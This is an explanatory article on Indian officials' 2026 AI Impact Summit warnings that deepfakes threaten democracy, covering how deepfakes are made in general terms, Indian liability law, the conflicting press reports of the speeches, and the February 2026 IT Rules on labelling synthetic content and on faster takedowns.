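# Indian officials' warning at the 2026 AI Impact Summit that deepfakes threaten democracy

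## What are deepfakes, and who answers for them under Indian law?

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, two senior officials warned of the harm deepfakes can do. Om Birla, Speaker of the Lok Sabha (the lower house of India's Parliament), called deepfakes and misinformation serious threats to democracy, according to the Lok Sabha press release *Deepfakes and Misinformation Pose Serious Threats to Democracy* (2026). *India signals tougher stance on deepfakes, Big Tech* (Patel, 2026) reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, wanted much stronger regulation. Days earlier, Vaishnaw's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had amended its rules for online platforms to cover content made with AI.

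A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to give a convincing but false depiction of a person or an event. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual content made with face-swapping software, and it is still associated with that origin. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, reviewed 826 academic papers and found a definition in 659 of them. About 95% of those definitions involved transferring one person's identity onto another, and about 95% involved an intent to deceive. A language model did most of the sorting, so the exact figures deserve only moderate trust, but the majorities are very large.

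The definition above does not require deceit, however. It depends on the impression the result gives, so a studio that clones an actor's voice, with her consent, to dub a film into Tamil has made a deepfake. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of edits. Colour correction leaves the event as it was, erasing a banner or thinning out a crowd changes the impression of it, and a face swap or cloned voice gives someone words or actions that were never theirs. Where deepfakes begin on this scale is a matter of judgement, and anyone drafting a law about them has to pick a point.

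### How people make them

The maker of a face swap starts with footage of the target, preferably from many angles and in varied light. Software finds the face in each frame, lines up the features and crops the picture. In the early method, one neural network, the encoder, compressed a face into a compact description of its pose and expression, and a second network, the decoder, learned to rebuild the target's face from such descriptions. When the decoder is given a description of somebody else's face, it draws the target with that person's expression. The software then blends the new face into the frame, matches the colours and compresses the video again, which hides many of the joins. Video is harder to fake than a still picture because, as Gazis and colleagues explain, the face, lighting and lips have to stay consistent from one frame to the next.

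Those early tools had to be trained anew for each person. According to *Why Fake?* (2026), a paper on deepfake detectors, later models such as SimSwap can transfer faces that were not in their training data. Liu and colleagues mention that these models still had trouble with extreme head positions and objects that cover part of the face.

To clone a voice, a model extracts from recordings the features that make a speaker recognisable, separately from the words. It can then read any text aloud in that voice, or convert another person's speech into it. For public figures, interviews and livestreams provide the recordings. A lip-sync tool can then redraw the mouth in genuine footage to match the new sound. This is probably the way to fake a politician that takes the least work, since the room, clothes and gestures are all real. Keeping the lips accurate across languages was still difficult in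 2025, according to Liu and colleagues, which is a significant limitation in India, where the constitution lists 22 languages.

A fully generated video needs no footage of the event, so a forger who once needed a real speech to alter can now invent both the speech and the rally. Gazis and colleagues describe this as a change from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. Many current systems are diffusion models. In training, developers add noise to real material step by step, and the model learns to reverse each step. To produce something new, the model starts from noise and removes it gradually, guided by the user's written description.

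Deepfakes have become cheap to make. Many of the tools are free or inexpensive, require no technical expertise and let users stay anonymous, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of generation close to zero. Making deepfakes has also become quicker, because models that can handle unfamiliar faces don't need the separate training that each target used to require.

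Deepfakes are convincing enough for serious crime. In January 2024 fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. That is convincing enough to start a rumour, though this is a single study and the figure would mean more alongside how often the same listeners believed real voices.

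### Fakes without AI

India has experienced both the new kind of fake and the old. In November 2023, a deepfake video circulated that appeared to show the actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift. Someone had used AI to put Mandanna's face on the woman in the original video, Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media personality.

A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing or splicing real material, or by giving it a false caption. Cheapfakes can also do grave harm. In 2018 Indians shared a WhatsApp clip of men on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. It came from a child-safety film shot in Karachi, Pakistan, but someone had cut the ending, in which the riders return the child. Such messages fed a panic over kidnappers, during which mobs in several states killed innocent strangers.

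The same clip also illustrates the difference between misinformation, which is any false content, and disinformation, which is false content spread with intent to deceive. Whoever removed the ending and passed off the rest as a real kidnapping was spreading disinformation, while a parent who forwarded the clip to warn the neighbours, with no intent to deceive them, was spreading misinformation.

Official usage is looser than this. *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to the Lok Sabha from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, calls deepfakes "misinformation powered by AI", but its next sentence refers to AI content that dishonestly or fraudulently deceives, which is disinformation. Researchers also blur the boundary between deepfakes and cheapfakes. Gazis and colleagues, for example, count the selective editing of true footage as a type of deepfake. It is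 better to keep cheapfakes separate, because otherwise every doctored clip counts as evidence of AI's effect on democracy, including clips that anyone with basic editing software could have made twenty years ago.

### The person behind the fake

Somebody who makes or posts a harmful fake in India can be prosecuted under laws that do not mention deepfakes, mainly the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act). *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024), an answer to the upper house from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists the relevant offences: identity theft (section 66C), cheating by personation (66D), violation of privacy (66E), and publishing obscene or sexually explicit material (67 and 67A). The ministry added that the Act and its rules do not distinguish between AI-generated content and other content when defining offences. A prosecutor in 2024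 therefore did not have to show that a fake was a deepfake rather than a cheapfake.

The general criminal law covers forgery and defamation. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024, also covers misinformation that causes public mischief (section 353) and organised cybercrime (section 111). Outlook Money reports that the government lists both provisions among its tools against deepfakes. Police can combine such provisions. Delhi police opened the Mandanna case under two forgery sections of the old Penal Code together with the IT Act's sections on identity theft and privacy, and in January 2024 they arrested a man whom they accused of making the video.

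Some provisions fit deepfakes less well. Section 66C covers the fraudulent or dishonest use of another person's password, electronic signature or "other unique identification feature", a phrase that has to be read broadly to include a face. A fabricated speech by a candidate, for example, contains no nudity and may not cheat anyone out of money. That leaves forgery, defamation and public mischief, each with its own test of intention or likely harm, which a prosecutor has to meet for the particular person accused.

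Victims can also sue in civil court for defamation damages or for an order forbidding further use of their name, face or voice. The actor Anil Kapoor obtained such an order, which also covered AI fakes, from the Delhi High Court in September 2023. The government also points to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which lets it penalise deepfakes that use personal data without consent, according to The Tribune's *India well equipped to tackle evolving online harms, cyber crimes*. But the Act exempts data that people have made public themselves, which includes most of a politician's speeches.

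### The platform that carries it

None of these laws helps much if nobody can find the person who made the deepfake, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights tracing content to its creator as one of the difficulties. Indian regulation therefore relies heavily on intermediaries, such as social networks, messaging apps and internet providers. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that this legal term covers anyone who receives, stores or sends material on behalf of another person.

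Section 79 of the IT Act gives intermediaries a protection that lawyers call safe harbour. An intermediary is generally not liable for information that third parties make available through it if it meets certain conditions, according to the text reproduced in the legal database Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*. The service must either only provide access to a communication system, or refrain from initiating the transmission, choosing who receives it, and selecting or modifying its contents. In both cases, it must also observe "due diligence" and follow the central government's guidelines.

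An intermediary loses the protection if it conspires in the unlawful act or aids it. It also loses the protection if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly after gaining "actual knowledge" of it or receiving a government notice. In 2015 the Supreme Court narrowed this second condition in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* by holding that actual knowledge means knowledge of a court order. A complaint from a private person is therefore not enough to end the protection under this clause.

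Suppose a user uploads a cloned recording of a candidate insulting a caste, and the government sends the platform a valid notice. If the platform takes the recording down in time and has met its other duties, only the uploader is liable. If it ignores the notice, the candidate can sue the platform and the police can try to charge it. In its February 2024 answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology named section 469 of the old Penal Code, on forgery meant to harm a reputation, as one possible charge.

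Section 79 is a defence and creates no offence, however, so losing safe harbour does not amount to a conviction. The candidate still has to prove defamation, and the prosecutor still has to prove that the company's conduct and state of mind match the crime. Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, an online digest of the statute, says that an intermediary in breach becomes liable for the third party's information, which is true only in the sense that it becomes exposed to such claims. The ministry has described the loss of safe harbour as automatic, but in a contested case a judge would still have to decide whether the platform had met the conditions.

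The guidelines that section 79 refers to are the IT Rules of 2021, which the ministry amended in 2022, 2023 and February 2026. Even before the latest amendment, the rules required platforms to tell users not to post eleven types of content, including misinformation, patently false information and the impersonation of another person. Platforms also had to act on court orders, government notices and complaints from people a user had impersonated. Dissatisfied users could appeal to a government-appointed committee.

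Some duties apply only to a "significant social media intermediary". In 2021 the government set the threshold at fifty lakh (5 million) registered users in India, in a notification quoted by The Tribune. A service above it must appoint a chief compliance officer, a contact person for the authorities and a grievance officer, all resident in India, and publish monthly compliance reports. The threshold is low for a country of India's size. By the figures in the same article, WhatsApp had 530 million Indian users, and even Twitter had 17.5 million.

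Parliament enacted Section 79, while the government issued the IT Rules. *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government*, a 2012 article by the non-profit PRS Legislative Research, explains that Parliament debates and votes on an Act but leaves details that may need frequent adjustment to the government, which issues them as rules under powers the Act grants. The IT Act, also available on Indian Kanoon, requires the government to lay every rule before both Houses for thirty days, and Parliament can change or annul it. Parliament seldom does so, which PRS partly blamed on committees having too few resources. The article was prompted by a rare attempt, a member's motion to annul the intermediary rules of 2011, which failed.

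Rules are much quicker to change than Acts. The 2011 rules gave intermediaries 36 hours to remove unlawful content. The 2026 amendment cut the limit for acting on official notices from 36 hours to three, as IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* reported. This change did not need a vote in either House. But rules have the force of law only within the limits of the parent Act, a point that the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) pressed on the ministry when the ministry published the draft amendments. The ministry can use the IT Rules to make safe harbour depend on a new duty of care, but it would need an Act to create a new crime of making deepfakes that carries a prison term.

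WITNESS also objected that the IT Rules are built around platforms, and would have preferred a dedicated framework for AI. Under section 79, a company whose own model generated a video at a user's request will find it much harder than a social network that only carries the video to say that it neither selected nor modified the contents.

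## What did Om Birla and Ashwini Vaishnaw say at the summit?

The India AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It followed government summits on AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The Bletchley meeting focused on the danger AI might pose to human survival. India, the first developing country to host one of these summits, focused on growth and development instead, according to *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026). The prime minister's official website lists seven working groups (PMIndia, 2026). One covered "Safe and Trusted AI", and none was devoted to elections or the news. The organisers had planned to finish on 20 February but added a day.

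As Speaker of the Lok Sabha, Birla presides over debates and does not make government policy, so his warning does not commit the government to anything. Vaishnaw is a cabinet minister who heads Railways, Information and Broadcasting, and MeitY, which writes the IT Rules. His complaint that regulation is too weak is therefore partly about his own ministry's work.

### Vaishnaw on trust, 16 February

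On the opening day, Vaishnaw held a public conversation with Charles Rivkin, chief executive of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios. The association organised the event with Vaishnaw's broadcasting ministry and two Indian partners. The main subject was copyright, but deepfakes came up when somebody asked about national security. The organisers' account, Creative First's *Rewarding our Creative Future in the Age of AI* (2026), does not mention deepfakes.

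According to BestMediaInfo (2026), Vaishnaw said that misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes "are attacking the foundation of our society", which he described as "the trust between institutions that society has created over centuries". A similar report from the news agency ANI, published as Lokmat Times' *In talks with over 30 countries on technical and legal solutions* (2026), adds that he named these institutions as family, social identities and governance. This definition is broad and does not single out elections. It covers a forged speech by a candidate, which falls under governance, and equally a cloned voice that tricks a grandmother out of her savings, which damages trust within a family.

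He also said that platforms, AI companies and creators must all take responsibility for trust, and that freedom of speech must come "with responsibility on the person who's speaking". ANI reports a milder sentence, in which free speech "relies on trust", and he may well have said both. The first is much stronger because it places a duty on speakers as well as on the companies that carry their speech.

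The two reports disagree on other points. ANI wrote that India was in talks with ministers from over 30 countries about technical and legal solutions, whereas BestMediaInfo wrote that Vaishnaw had met ministers from more than 20. Neither number appears in a quotation. ANI also reported that Vaishnaw called action against deepfakes and data breaches "non-negotiable", while BestMediaInfo reported that he said this about protecting children. BestMediaInfo is probably the safer guide here because it quotes whole sentences on the point. The difference matters because strict rules on political fakes are far more contentious than strict rules on fabricated sexual images of children, which hardly anyone opposes.

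### The call for "much stronger regulation", 17 February

The next day Vaishnaw briefed the press at the summit. "I think we need a much stronger regulation on deepfakes," he said, according to a Press Trust of India (PTI) report carried by NewsDrum. He said the problem was growing daily and the government had begun talks with industry about what it would need "beyond what we already have". He added that a parliamentary committee had already studied the matter and that "we must definitely create that consensus within Parliament" for tighter restrictions. *India in Talks With Social Media Platforms on Age-Based Restrictions* (Kanchwala, 2026) leaves out the word "much", but PTI quotes him using it twice.

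Here too, the harms he mentioned were to children and to society in general. According to the longer agency report in NDTV's *In Talks With Social Media Platforms On Age-Based Limits*, he also spoke that day about age limits for social media, payment for news publishers, and the duty of Netflix, YouTube, Meta and X to respect the Constitution. He did not mention elections in any of the remarks these outlets published.

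The timing was odd because Vaishnaw was asking for further measures before anyone could know what MeitY's new rules on AI-generated content would achieve. The ministry had notified them only a week earlier, on 10 February, and they would not take effect until the 20th. His appeal to Parliament suggests that he wanted an Act rather than more rules, but it may also have been meant to put pressure on the companies he was negotiating with. None of the published quotations mentions a bill, and the reports do not make clear which he intended.

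### Where "democracy" comes from

None of these quotations contains the word "democracy". According to an aggregator site, Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "direct attack on democracy" at the summit, but none of the fuller reports of his remarks there include the phrase.

Vaishnaw had already warned that deepfakes threaten democracy more than two years before the summit. In November 2023, soon after the Mandanna video circulated, he met platforms and AI companies and promised draft regulations. Rizwan (2023) reported in *Indias Plan To Tackle Deepfake* that he described deepfakes as an emerging threat to democracy. Six days later, Storyboard18 published an interview headlined *Deepfakes pose a big threat to democracy and social institutions* (2023).

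The clearest quotation comes from the Lok Sabha, where Vaishnaw said during Question Hour on 3 December 2025 that "fake news is a threat to our democracy today", as The Wire reported. He also demanded strict action on both fake news and AI-generated deepfakes. But he was answering a question about misleading stories on social media and private news channels, most of which require no AI, so it would be wrong to cite the quotation as if it were about deepfakes alone.

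In the exchange that followed, Manickam Tagore, a member of the opposition Congress party, complained that the minister's written reply contained "zero data". He asked whether the government had punished even one major news channel or influential account for false stories about opposition leaders, and if not, why it went after only its own critics. Vaishnaw replied that the government and the Press Council looked at every complaint, but he cited no case.

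The rules on AI-generated content were still a draft at that point. News On AIR's *Information and Broadcasting Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says fake news is threat* (2025), from the state broadcaster, reports that Vaishnaw told members the government had published the draft, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy* adds that consultation was under way. In December he spoke of a "delicate balance" between free speech and the protection of democracy. By February, with the rules final, he was stressing the responsibilities of the speaker. His position seems to have hardened, but the contrast is limited evidence because he was replying to the opposition on one occasion and talking with a film executive on the other.

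### Modi's version, 19 February

Prime Minister Narendra Modi formally inaugurated the summit on its fourth day. He wrote afterwards on X that "AI deepfakes and fabricated content are destabilizing open societies," in a post reproduced by PMIndia (2026). In the speech, he said digital content should carry labels, like the nutrition labels on food, so that people can tell what is real from what is AI-generated. He wanted global standards for this labeling, along with watermarking, which embeds a signal in the content to mark it as AI-made.

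Modi's phrase "open societies" is closer to "democracy" than anything in Vaishnaw's reported summit remarks. Modi described harm already under way but did not name an open society that deepfakes had destabilised. The labelling he proposed covers only part of the problem he described, since a label can show viewers that software made a video but does nothing about a genuine clip with a false caption.

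### Birla's warning, 20 February

Birla spoke on the last scheduled day, at a session called "AI for Democracy". The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, and Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, a university linked to the Gayatri Pariwar spiritual movement, organised the session.

The phrase "serious threats to democracy" comes from the Lok Sabha press release, which paraphrases Birla in both its English and Hindi texts. The only words the English text quotes directly from him are "AI is a means, not an end". ANI's report, which Lokmat Times ran as *Deepfakes, misinformation pose serious threats to democracy* (2026), put the phrase in quotation marks in its headline, presenting the paraphrase as Birla's own words.

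The warning may not have been part of Birla's speech. The release begins with the paragraph about deepfakes, followed by a link to a post by Birla on X and then the account of the session. Machine transcripts of the speech appear in Digital Watch's *AI for Democracy* (2026) and *Impact & the Role of AI How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Everything* (2026), and neither contains the word "deepfake" in Birla's part. But Birla spoke in Hindi, and the software translated it badly. One long stretch is little more than the words "our language, our culture" repeated, and he could have given the warning there. The legible parts cover paperless state assemblies, an AI tool for searching old debates, and the moral education of the young. The closest they come to a warning is a garbled remark that technology can take a wrong direction.

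The Lok Sabha published the warning in a release under Birla's name, so it is safe to attribute it to him, though the exact words are less certain. The emphasis in the headlines is misleading because most of the release is about what AI can do for democracy, such as translating parliamentary debates into regional languages and making thousands of hours of records searchable. On deepfakes, Birla called for "robust safeguards" but proposed no particular law.

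### Two other speakers at Birla's session

Martin Chungong, secretary general of the IPU, spoke just before Birla, mainly about the power of technology companies. The speech, which the IPU published as *Democracy Cannot Be Automated* (Chungong, 2026), has one sentence on deepfakes, noting that people have used them to discredit politicians and that women suffer most. Chungong argued that a handful of technology companies are worth more than the entire stock markets of major industrial nations, while software helps decide who gets a loan or public services and whom the authorities watch. If a few companies control such systems without meaningful public oversight, that is a problem for democracy even without deception.

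On this view, India's approach addresses a small part of the problem and could make the rest worse. If the law requires platforms to judge what is synthetic and remove content quickly, they gain more say over what Indians can see. Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, made a related complaint about the summit, telling Krishnan that it "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments".

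Lajos Oláh, deputy speaker of Hungary's parliament, made the session's fullest argument about deepfakes. He said the worst outcome would be citizens believing nothing at all, rather than falling for a particular fake. Politicians caught in genuine scandals would then dismiss the evidence as fabricated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Oláh expected elections to survive in form but gradually lose their meaning, though he gave no evidence that this had begun.

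Speakers at the session gave very few examples. The host, Chinmay Pandya, cited the Romanian constitutional court's annulment of a presidential election, which he blamed on AI. Nobody mentions an Indian election in the legible parts of the Digital Watch transcript, although India had held the largest election in history less than two years earlier.

### The closing briefing

A few hours after the session, Vaishnaw discussed the new rules at the closing press briefing on 20 February, the day they took effect. A reporter asked about synthetically generated information (SGI), the rules' term for realistic audio or visuals that somebody has made or altered by computer. Vaishnaw answered that watermarking was essential because people should know whether content is real or AI-generated, and that whatever is illegal in the physical world is illegal online too. He said he had "not found anyone who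 has opposed it", according to ANI's report in Lokmat Times, *What is illegal offline is illegal online* (2026).

That is hard to reconcile with what another journalist had just told him. Digital Watch's transcript, *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), records the journalist saying that companies had been "fairly critical, both off the record and on the record", of the compliance deadline and the time allowed for takedowns. Perhaps Vaishnaw meant that no minister or executive had objected to the principle of labelling in his meetings, but his statement was wrong as a description of opinion about the rules.

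ANI also reported that he said three countries wanted a framework like India's, apparently in answer to the question about SGI. In the transcript, he says this about India's data protection law. About the SGI rules, he says more vaguely that many countries had congratulated India and that others would follow. The transcript is machine-generated and rough, but "data protection framework" appears several times around the remark, so it is more likely that ANI combined two answers. The remark is therefore probably not evidence that the three countries wanted India's deepfake rules.

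### A declaration without deepfakes

The summit's declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) later gave a total of more than 90. The declaration is non-binding.

The text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains nothing on deepfakes, synthetic media, misinformation or elections. Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" supports security, voluntary measures by industry and unspecified technical solutions, and takes note of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. It doesn't mention watermarks or labels, although Modi had asked for global standards on them two days earlier. The word "democratic" appears in the title of a charter on the "Democratic Diffusion of AI", where it means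 giving more countries access to the technology.

The declaration probably omits the warning because its signatories are so varied. Vaishnaw said at the briefing that agreement on the text was already wide and that he was waiting for more signatures. Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States are unlikely to all endorse a text that says much about political speech. The other governments may still have considered deepfakes harmful, but the warning came from Indian officials and the summit as a body did not adopt it.

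### The claims to be tested

Vaishnaw, Birla and Modi made at least three separate claims, and the evidence for one may not support another.

Most people take "threat to democracy" to mean that fakes mislead voters. Birla came closest to this claim, in the release's wording about protecting democratic debate from "manipulation and confusion". Proving it would require evidence that political fakes reached many Indians, that enough of them believed what they saw, and that the belief affected how they voted. A fake can reach many people without being believed or changing votes. Both officials also spoke of deepfakes together with misinformation in general, which includes cheapfakes.

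Vaishnaw's main claim at the summit was that fakes erode trust in institutions. This could be true even if no fake ever changed a vote. It is also harder to test, because Indians may lose trust in a party, a broadcaster or the police for many reasons unrelated to AI. Experiments can help by comparing people who have seen fakes with similar people who have not. If Oláh is right, those who have seen fakes should also become more likely to doubt genuine recordings.

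Vaishnaw also said that existing rules are too weak. He could have meant that the law lacks the necessary offences and powers, or that the authorities have them but seldom use them. Only the first is a reason to pass a new law, and Tagore's question about punishments suggests the second. Proof that deepfakes do great damage would not show which is true. Finding out requires looking at what the law already requires, starting with the rules that came into force on the day Birla spoke.

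## What do India's February 2026 rules on AI-generated content require?

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the amendment in the official gazette on 10 February 2026, as notification G.S.R. 120(E), and gave companies ten days to prepare. A service that neglects the new duties risks losing safe harbour, its legal protection from liability for what users post. Some of the duties apply only to synthetically generated information (SGI), but the shorter takedown deadlines apply to all content on a platform, including content made without AI. Companies were already criticising those deadlines at the time of the summit.

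On 11 February the ministry followed up with answers to frequently asked questions. The text appears in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* with a disclaimer that it is not a legal document. The answers are good evidence of how officials understand the rules, but a judge could interpret the rules differently.

### What counts as SGI

The legal publisher SCC Online (2026) sets out the definition. A file has to meet four conditions:

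1. It is audio, visual or audio-visual.
2. Somebody has created, generated, modified or altered it "artificially or algorithmically", using a computer resource.
3. It appears to be real, authentic or true.
4. It depicts a person or an event in a way that is, or probably will seem, indistinguishable from a natural person or a real-world event.

AI-generated text does not meet the first condition, so it is not SGI, as Freshfields notes. A chatbot's invented news story about a candidate therefore needs no label, although a cloned voice reading it aloud does. IANS reported that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, nonetheless included synthetic text among the deepfake threats he described to the Lok Sabha in August 2026.

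The second condition requires only the use of a computer resource and does not mention AI. On a plain reading, that includes ordinary editing software, and therefore some cheapfakes. For example, someone used a computer to cut the ending of the 2018 kidnapping clip, and the result passed for a real crime. The rules exempt routine editing only if it leaves the meaning materially intact, and this cut reversed the meaning. The clip would probably count as SGI if somebody posted it today, but the complete film with a false caption would not, because the film itself is unaltered. MeitY's own examples all involve synthetic people, voices or events, so officials may not have meant the definition to be as broad as its wording.

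The last two conditions are about realism. An obvious cartoon of the prime minister does not meet them, but a lifelike newsreader who resembles no living person does, since the definition requires only that the figure could be mistaken for a natural person. Intent is irrelevant, as it is to the meaning of "deepfake". Consent is also irrelevant, so a cloned voice in a Tamil dub counts as SGI even if the actor agreed to the cloning.

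The rules contain three exclusions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing that does not materially distort the substance, context or meaning. Examples include colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression. MeitY adds cropping, and blurring faces or number plates to protect privacy.

The rules also exempt good-faith work on documents, presentations, educational or training materials and research, even when the content is illustrative or hypothetical, as long as it does not produce a false document or electronic record. A teacher could presumably show a class a realistic reconstruction of a historical speech without a label. The exemption would be much harder to claim if a pupil then posted the clip on Instagram without mentioning the lesson.

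The remaining exclusion covers using computers solely to improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation, description or searchability, without generating or manipulating any material part of the original. Subtitles qualify, but the Tamil dub probably does not, even though it is a translation, because the software generated a new voice track.

The ministry stressed in its answers, reported by ThePrint, that "not every AI-assisted creation or editing qualifies as SGI." But none of the exclusions mentions satire, art or news reporting. A satirist has to argue either that nobody would mistake the work for something real or that the rules permit it with a label.

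### Banned, or allowed with a label

Services that offer tools for making SGI must take reasonable technical measures to prevent certain kinds of it altogether. MeitY gives five:

- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images made or shared without consent, and other obscene or pornographic content
- deceptive impersonation, including fakes of people "making statements they never made"
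- false documents and electronic records, such as identity cards, certificates and official letters
- material that helps somebody prepare explosives or weapons
- fabricated recordings of events that did not occur, with riots, attacks and election violence as the examples

All other SGI is allowed if it carries a label and identifying data.

The line between banned and labelled content is hard to draw for fakes of real people. All SGI can pass for real, by definition. The ban covers SGI that falsely depicts a real person's identity, voice, actions or statements, or a real event, in a way that can deceive. Read literally, it covers almost every deepfake of a politician made without their consent. That would leave mainly fakes made with consent, invented people and honest reconstructions to be labelled.

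MeitY's answers do not settle whether a label can keep a fake out of the banned category. A comedian might clone a minister's voice for a sketch and keep the words "AI-generated" on the screen throughout. Few viewers would be deceived, which suggests that the sketch is lawful. But the labelling duty applies only to SGI that the rules do not already prohibit, so a cautious company may block the sketch because the minister never said those things, without considering the label. The more sensible reading is that a clear label counts in deciding whether a fake can deceive, since otherwise labels would not protect realistic political satire.

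### Duties of the companies that make the tools

The duties to prevent and label fall first on intermediaries whose services let users create or modify SGI, such as image generators, voice-cloning sites and the AI features in social media apps. If the SGI is allowed, they must put a clear and prominent label on visual content and an audible disclosure before audio-only content.

Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent provenance metadata (data attached to the file that records how and with what tool it was made) or another technical marker, such as a unique identifier. The metadata helps a platform or an investigator trace the file to its source. According to SCC Online, though, the data has to identify the tool or service, not the user. Police would still need the company's account records to find a person.

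The company must not let users remove or hide any of this. MeitY's examples are a "remove watermark" button and an option to "export without metadata". This limits what the company may build into its product, but it cannot stop somebody from cropping out a label with other software.

A larger gap is that the IT Rules bind intermediaries, and a forger who runs a freely downloaded model on a laptop may not be using one. In that case, nobody has a duty to refuse the request or add the label, and the rules can apply only once somebody uploads the fake.

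Every intermediary must also tell its users, at least once every three months, what happens to people who break its terms or the law. Intermediaries that offer SGI tools must add that misuse can be punished under several statutes, including the laws on sexual offences against children and sexual harassment at work, and the Representation of the People Act of 1951, India's main election law. In two places, the original notification mistakenly referred to the code of criminal procedure without also citing the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which defines the crimes. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) fixed this on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect.

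When an intermediary learns of a violation involving SGI, through a complaint or on its own, it must act quickly, but this duty has no deadline in hours. It can remove the content, or suspend the user's account while preserving the evidence. Where the law requires it, the intermediary must also disclose the user's identity to the complainant.

### Duties of the large platforms

The new rule 4(1A), as the government portal Vikaspedia describes it, requires significant social media intermediaries to check for SGI before a post appears. The platform must ask the user to declare whether the content is SGI, then use reasonable technical measures to verify the answer, taking into account the content's nature, format and source. If the declaration or the check shows that the content is SGI, the platform must display it with a clear and prominent label.

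MeitY's example of how this may work is a box marked "AI-generated: Yes/No", followed by a scan for metadata and other signs of AI. The scan matters when users answer no, as anyone intending to deceive would.

It is unclear how good the check has to be. A platform that knowingly permits or promotes SGI in breach of the rules, or fails to act on it, is treated as having failed in due diligence. This suggests that a company is safe if it checks in good faith and still misses a skilful fake. But according to SCC Online, the platform is also responsible for ensuring that no AI-generated content goes out without a declaration or label, which no detector can guarantee. If judges treat this as a strict duty, every missed fake puts safe harbour at risk. If they treat it as part of the duty to take reasonable steps, much will depend on what detectors can do.

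It is also unclear how far the rule applies to WhatsApp. The duty applies before users "display, upload or publish" information, and those words fit a public post better than a private message. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, and it could not scan a video in transit without changing how the service works.

Under the amended rules, a platform that removes content to comply with them, including by automated tools, does not breach section 79's condition against selecting or modifying what it carries. Companies might otherwise have feared that policing content would break that condition.

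### The takedown deadlines

The amendment shortened four deadlines. MeitY lists the old and new limits side by side.

| What starts the clock | Rule | Until 19 February 2026 | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
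| Certain complaints seeking removal of content that users may not post under rule 3(1)(b) | Proviso to 3(2)(a)(i) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user grievance | 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

According to LexisNexis' explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*, these shorter time limits apply to all content, "not just AI-generated posts". A typed paragraph that an official considers defamatory is subject to the same three-hour limit as a deepfake. The amendment's most drastic change is therefore to the handling of unlawful content in general, although many headlines presented it as a set of deepfake rules.

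The three-hour limit runs from the moment the platform receives the order or notice, however long the content has been online. A police officer who sends a notice must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. A separate amendment to the same rule, which took effect on 15 November 2025, requires the notice to give reasons. Digital India says that amendment was meant to make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable. The government can also block content under section 69A of the IT Act, which has its own procedure.

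A valid complaint starts the two-hour limit without the involvement of a judge or an official. This does not conflict with *Shreya Singhal*, because that ruling concerned "actual knowledge", while handling complaints on time is part of due diligence, a separate condition of safe harbour. A platform that ignores a valid complaint for two hours therefore risks losing its protection even without "actual knowledge".

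### A fake concession two days before polling

Suppose polls open at 7 am on a Thursday. At 7 am that Tuesday, an anonymous account on a large platform posts a fake video in which a candidate appears to concede defeat and tell supporters not to vote. Somebody cloned the candidate's voice and altered the lip movements in footage of an old press conference.

The video is SGI, and it is in the banned category because it shows a real person making a statement he never made. If the forger used an online service, the company should have had measures to refuse the request. The company has no deadline to meet, and one failure does not prove its measures were unreasonable. If the forger used software on a home computer, there may be no company to hold responsible at this stage.

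The uploader has to declare that the video is AI-generated but will presumably lie. The amendment does not make a false declaration an offence. The uploader risks losing the account and, if the police can identify them, being prosecuted under the criminal code or election law.

The platform has to check the declaration before the video appears. If its software detects the fake, a label is probably not enough, and the platform should block the post. If the software finds nothing, the video is published like any other. The platform may have done everything reasonable, but once somebody alerts it, it can no longer claim it didn't know about the fake.

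If the candidate complains at 9 am on Tuesday, the platform's deadline depends on how it classifies the complaint. If it treats the video as impersonation, it must remove it by 11 am. If it treats the complaint as one about false information, it has 36 hours, until 9 pm on Wednesday, and the video can circulate for nearly all the time left before the vote. A general grievance would not be due until the following Tuesday, five days after polling. The candidate should therefore use the word "impersonation" and complain himself or through somebody acting for him.

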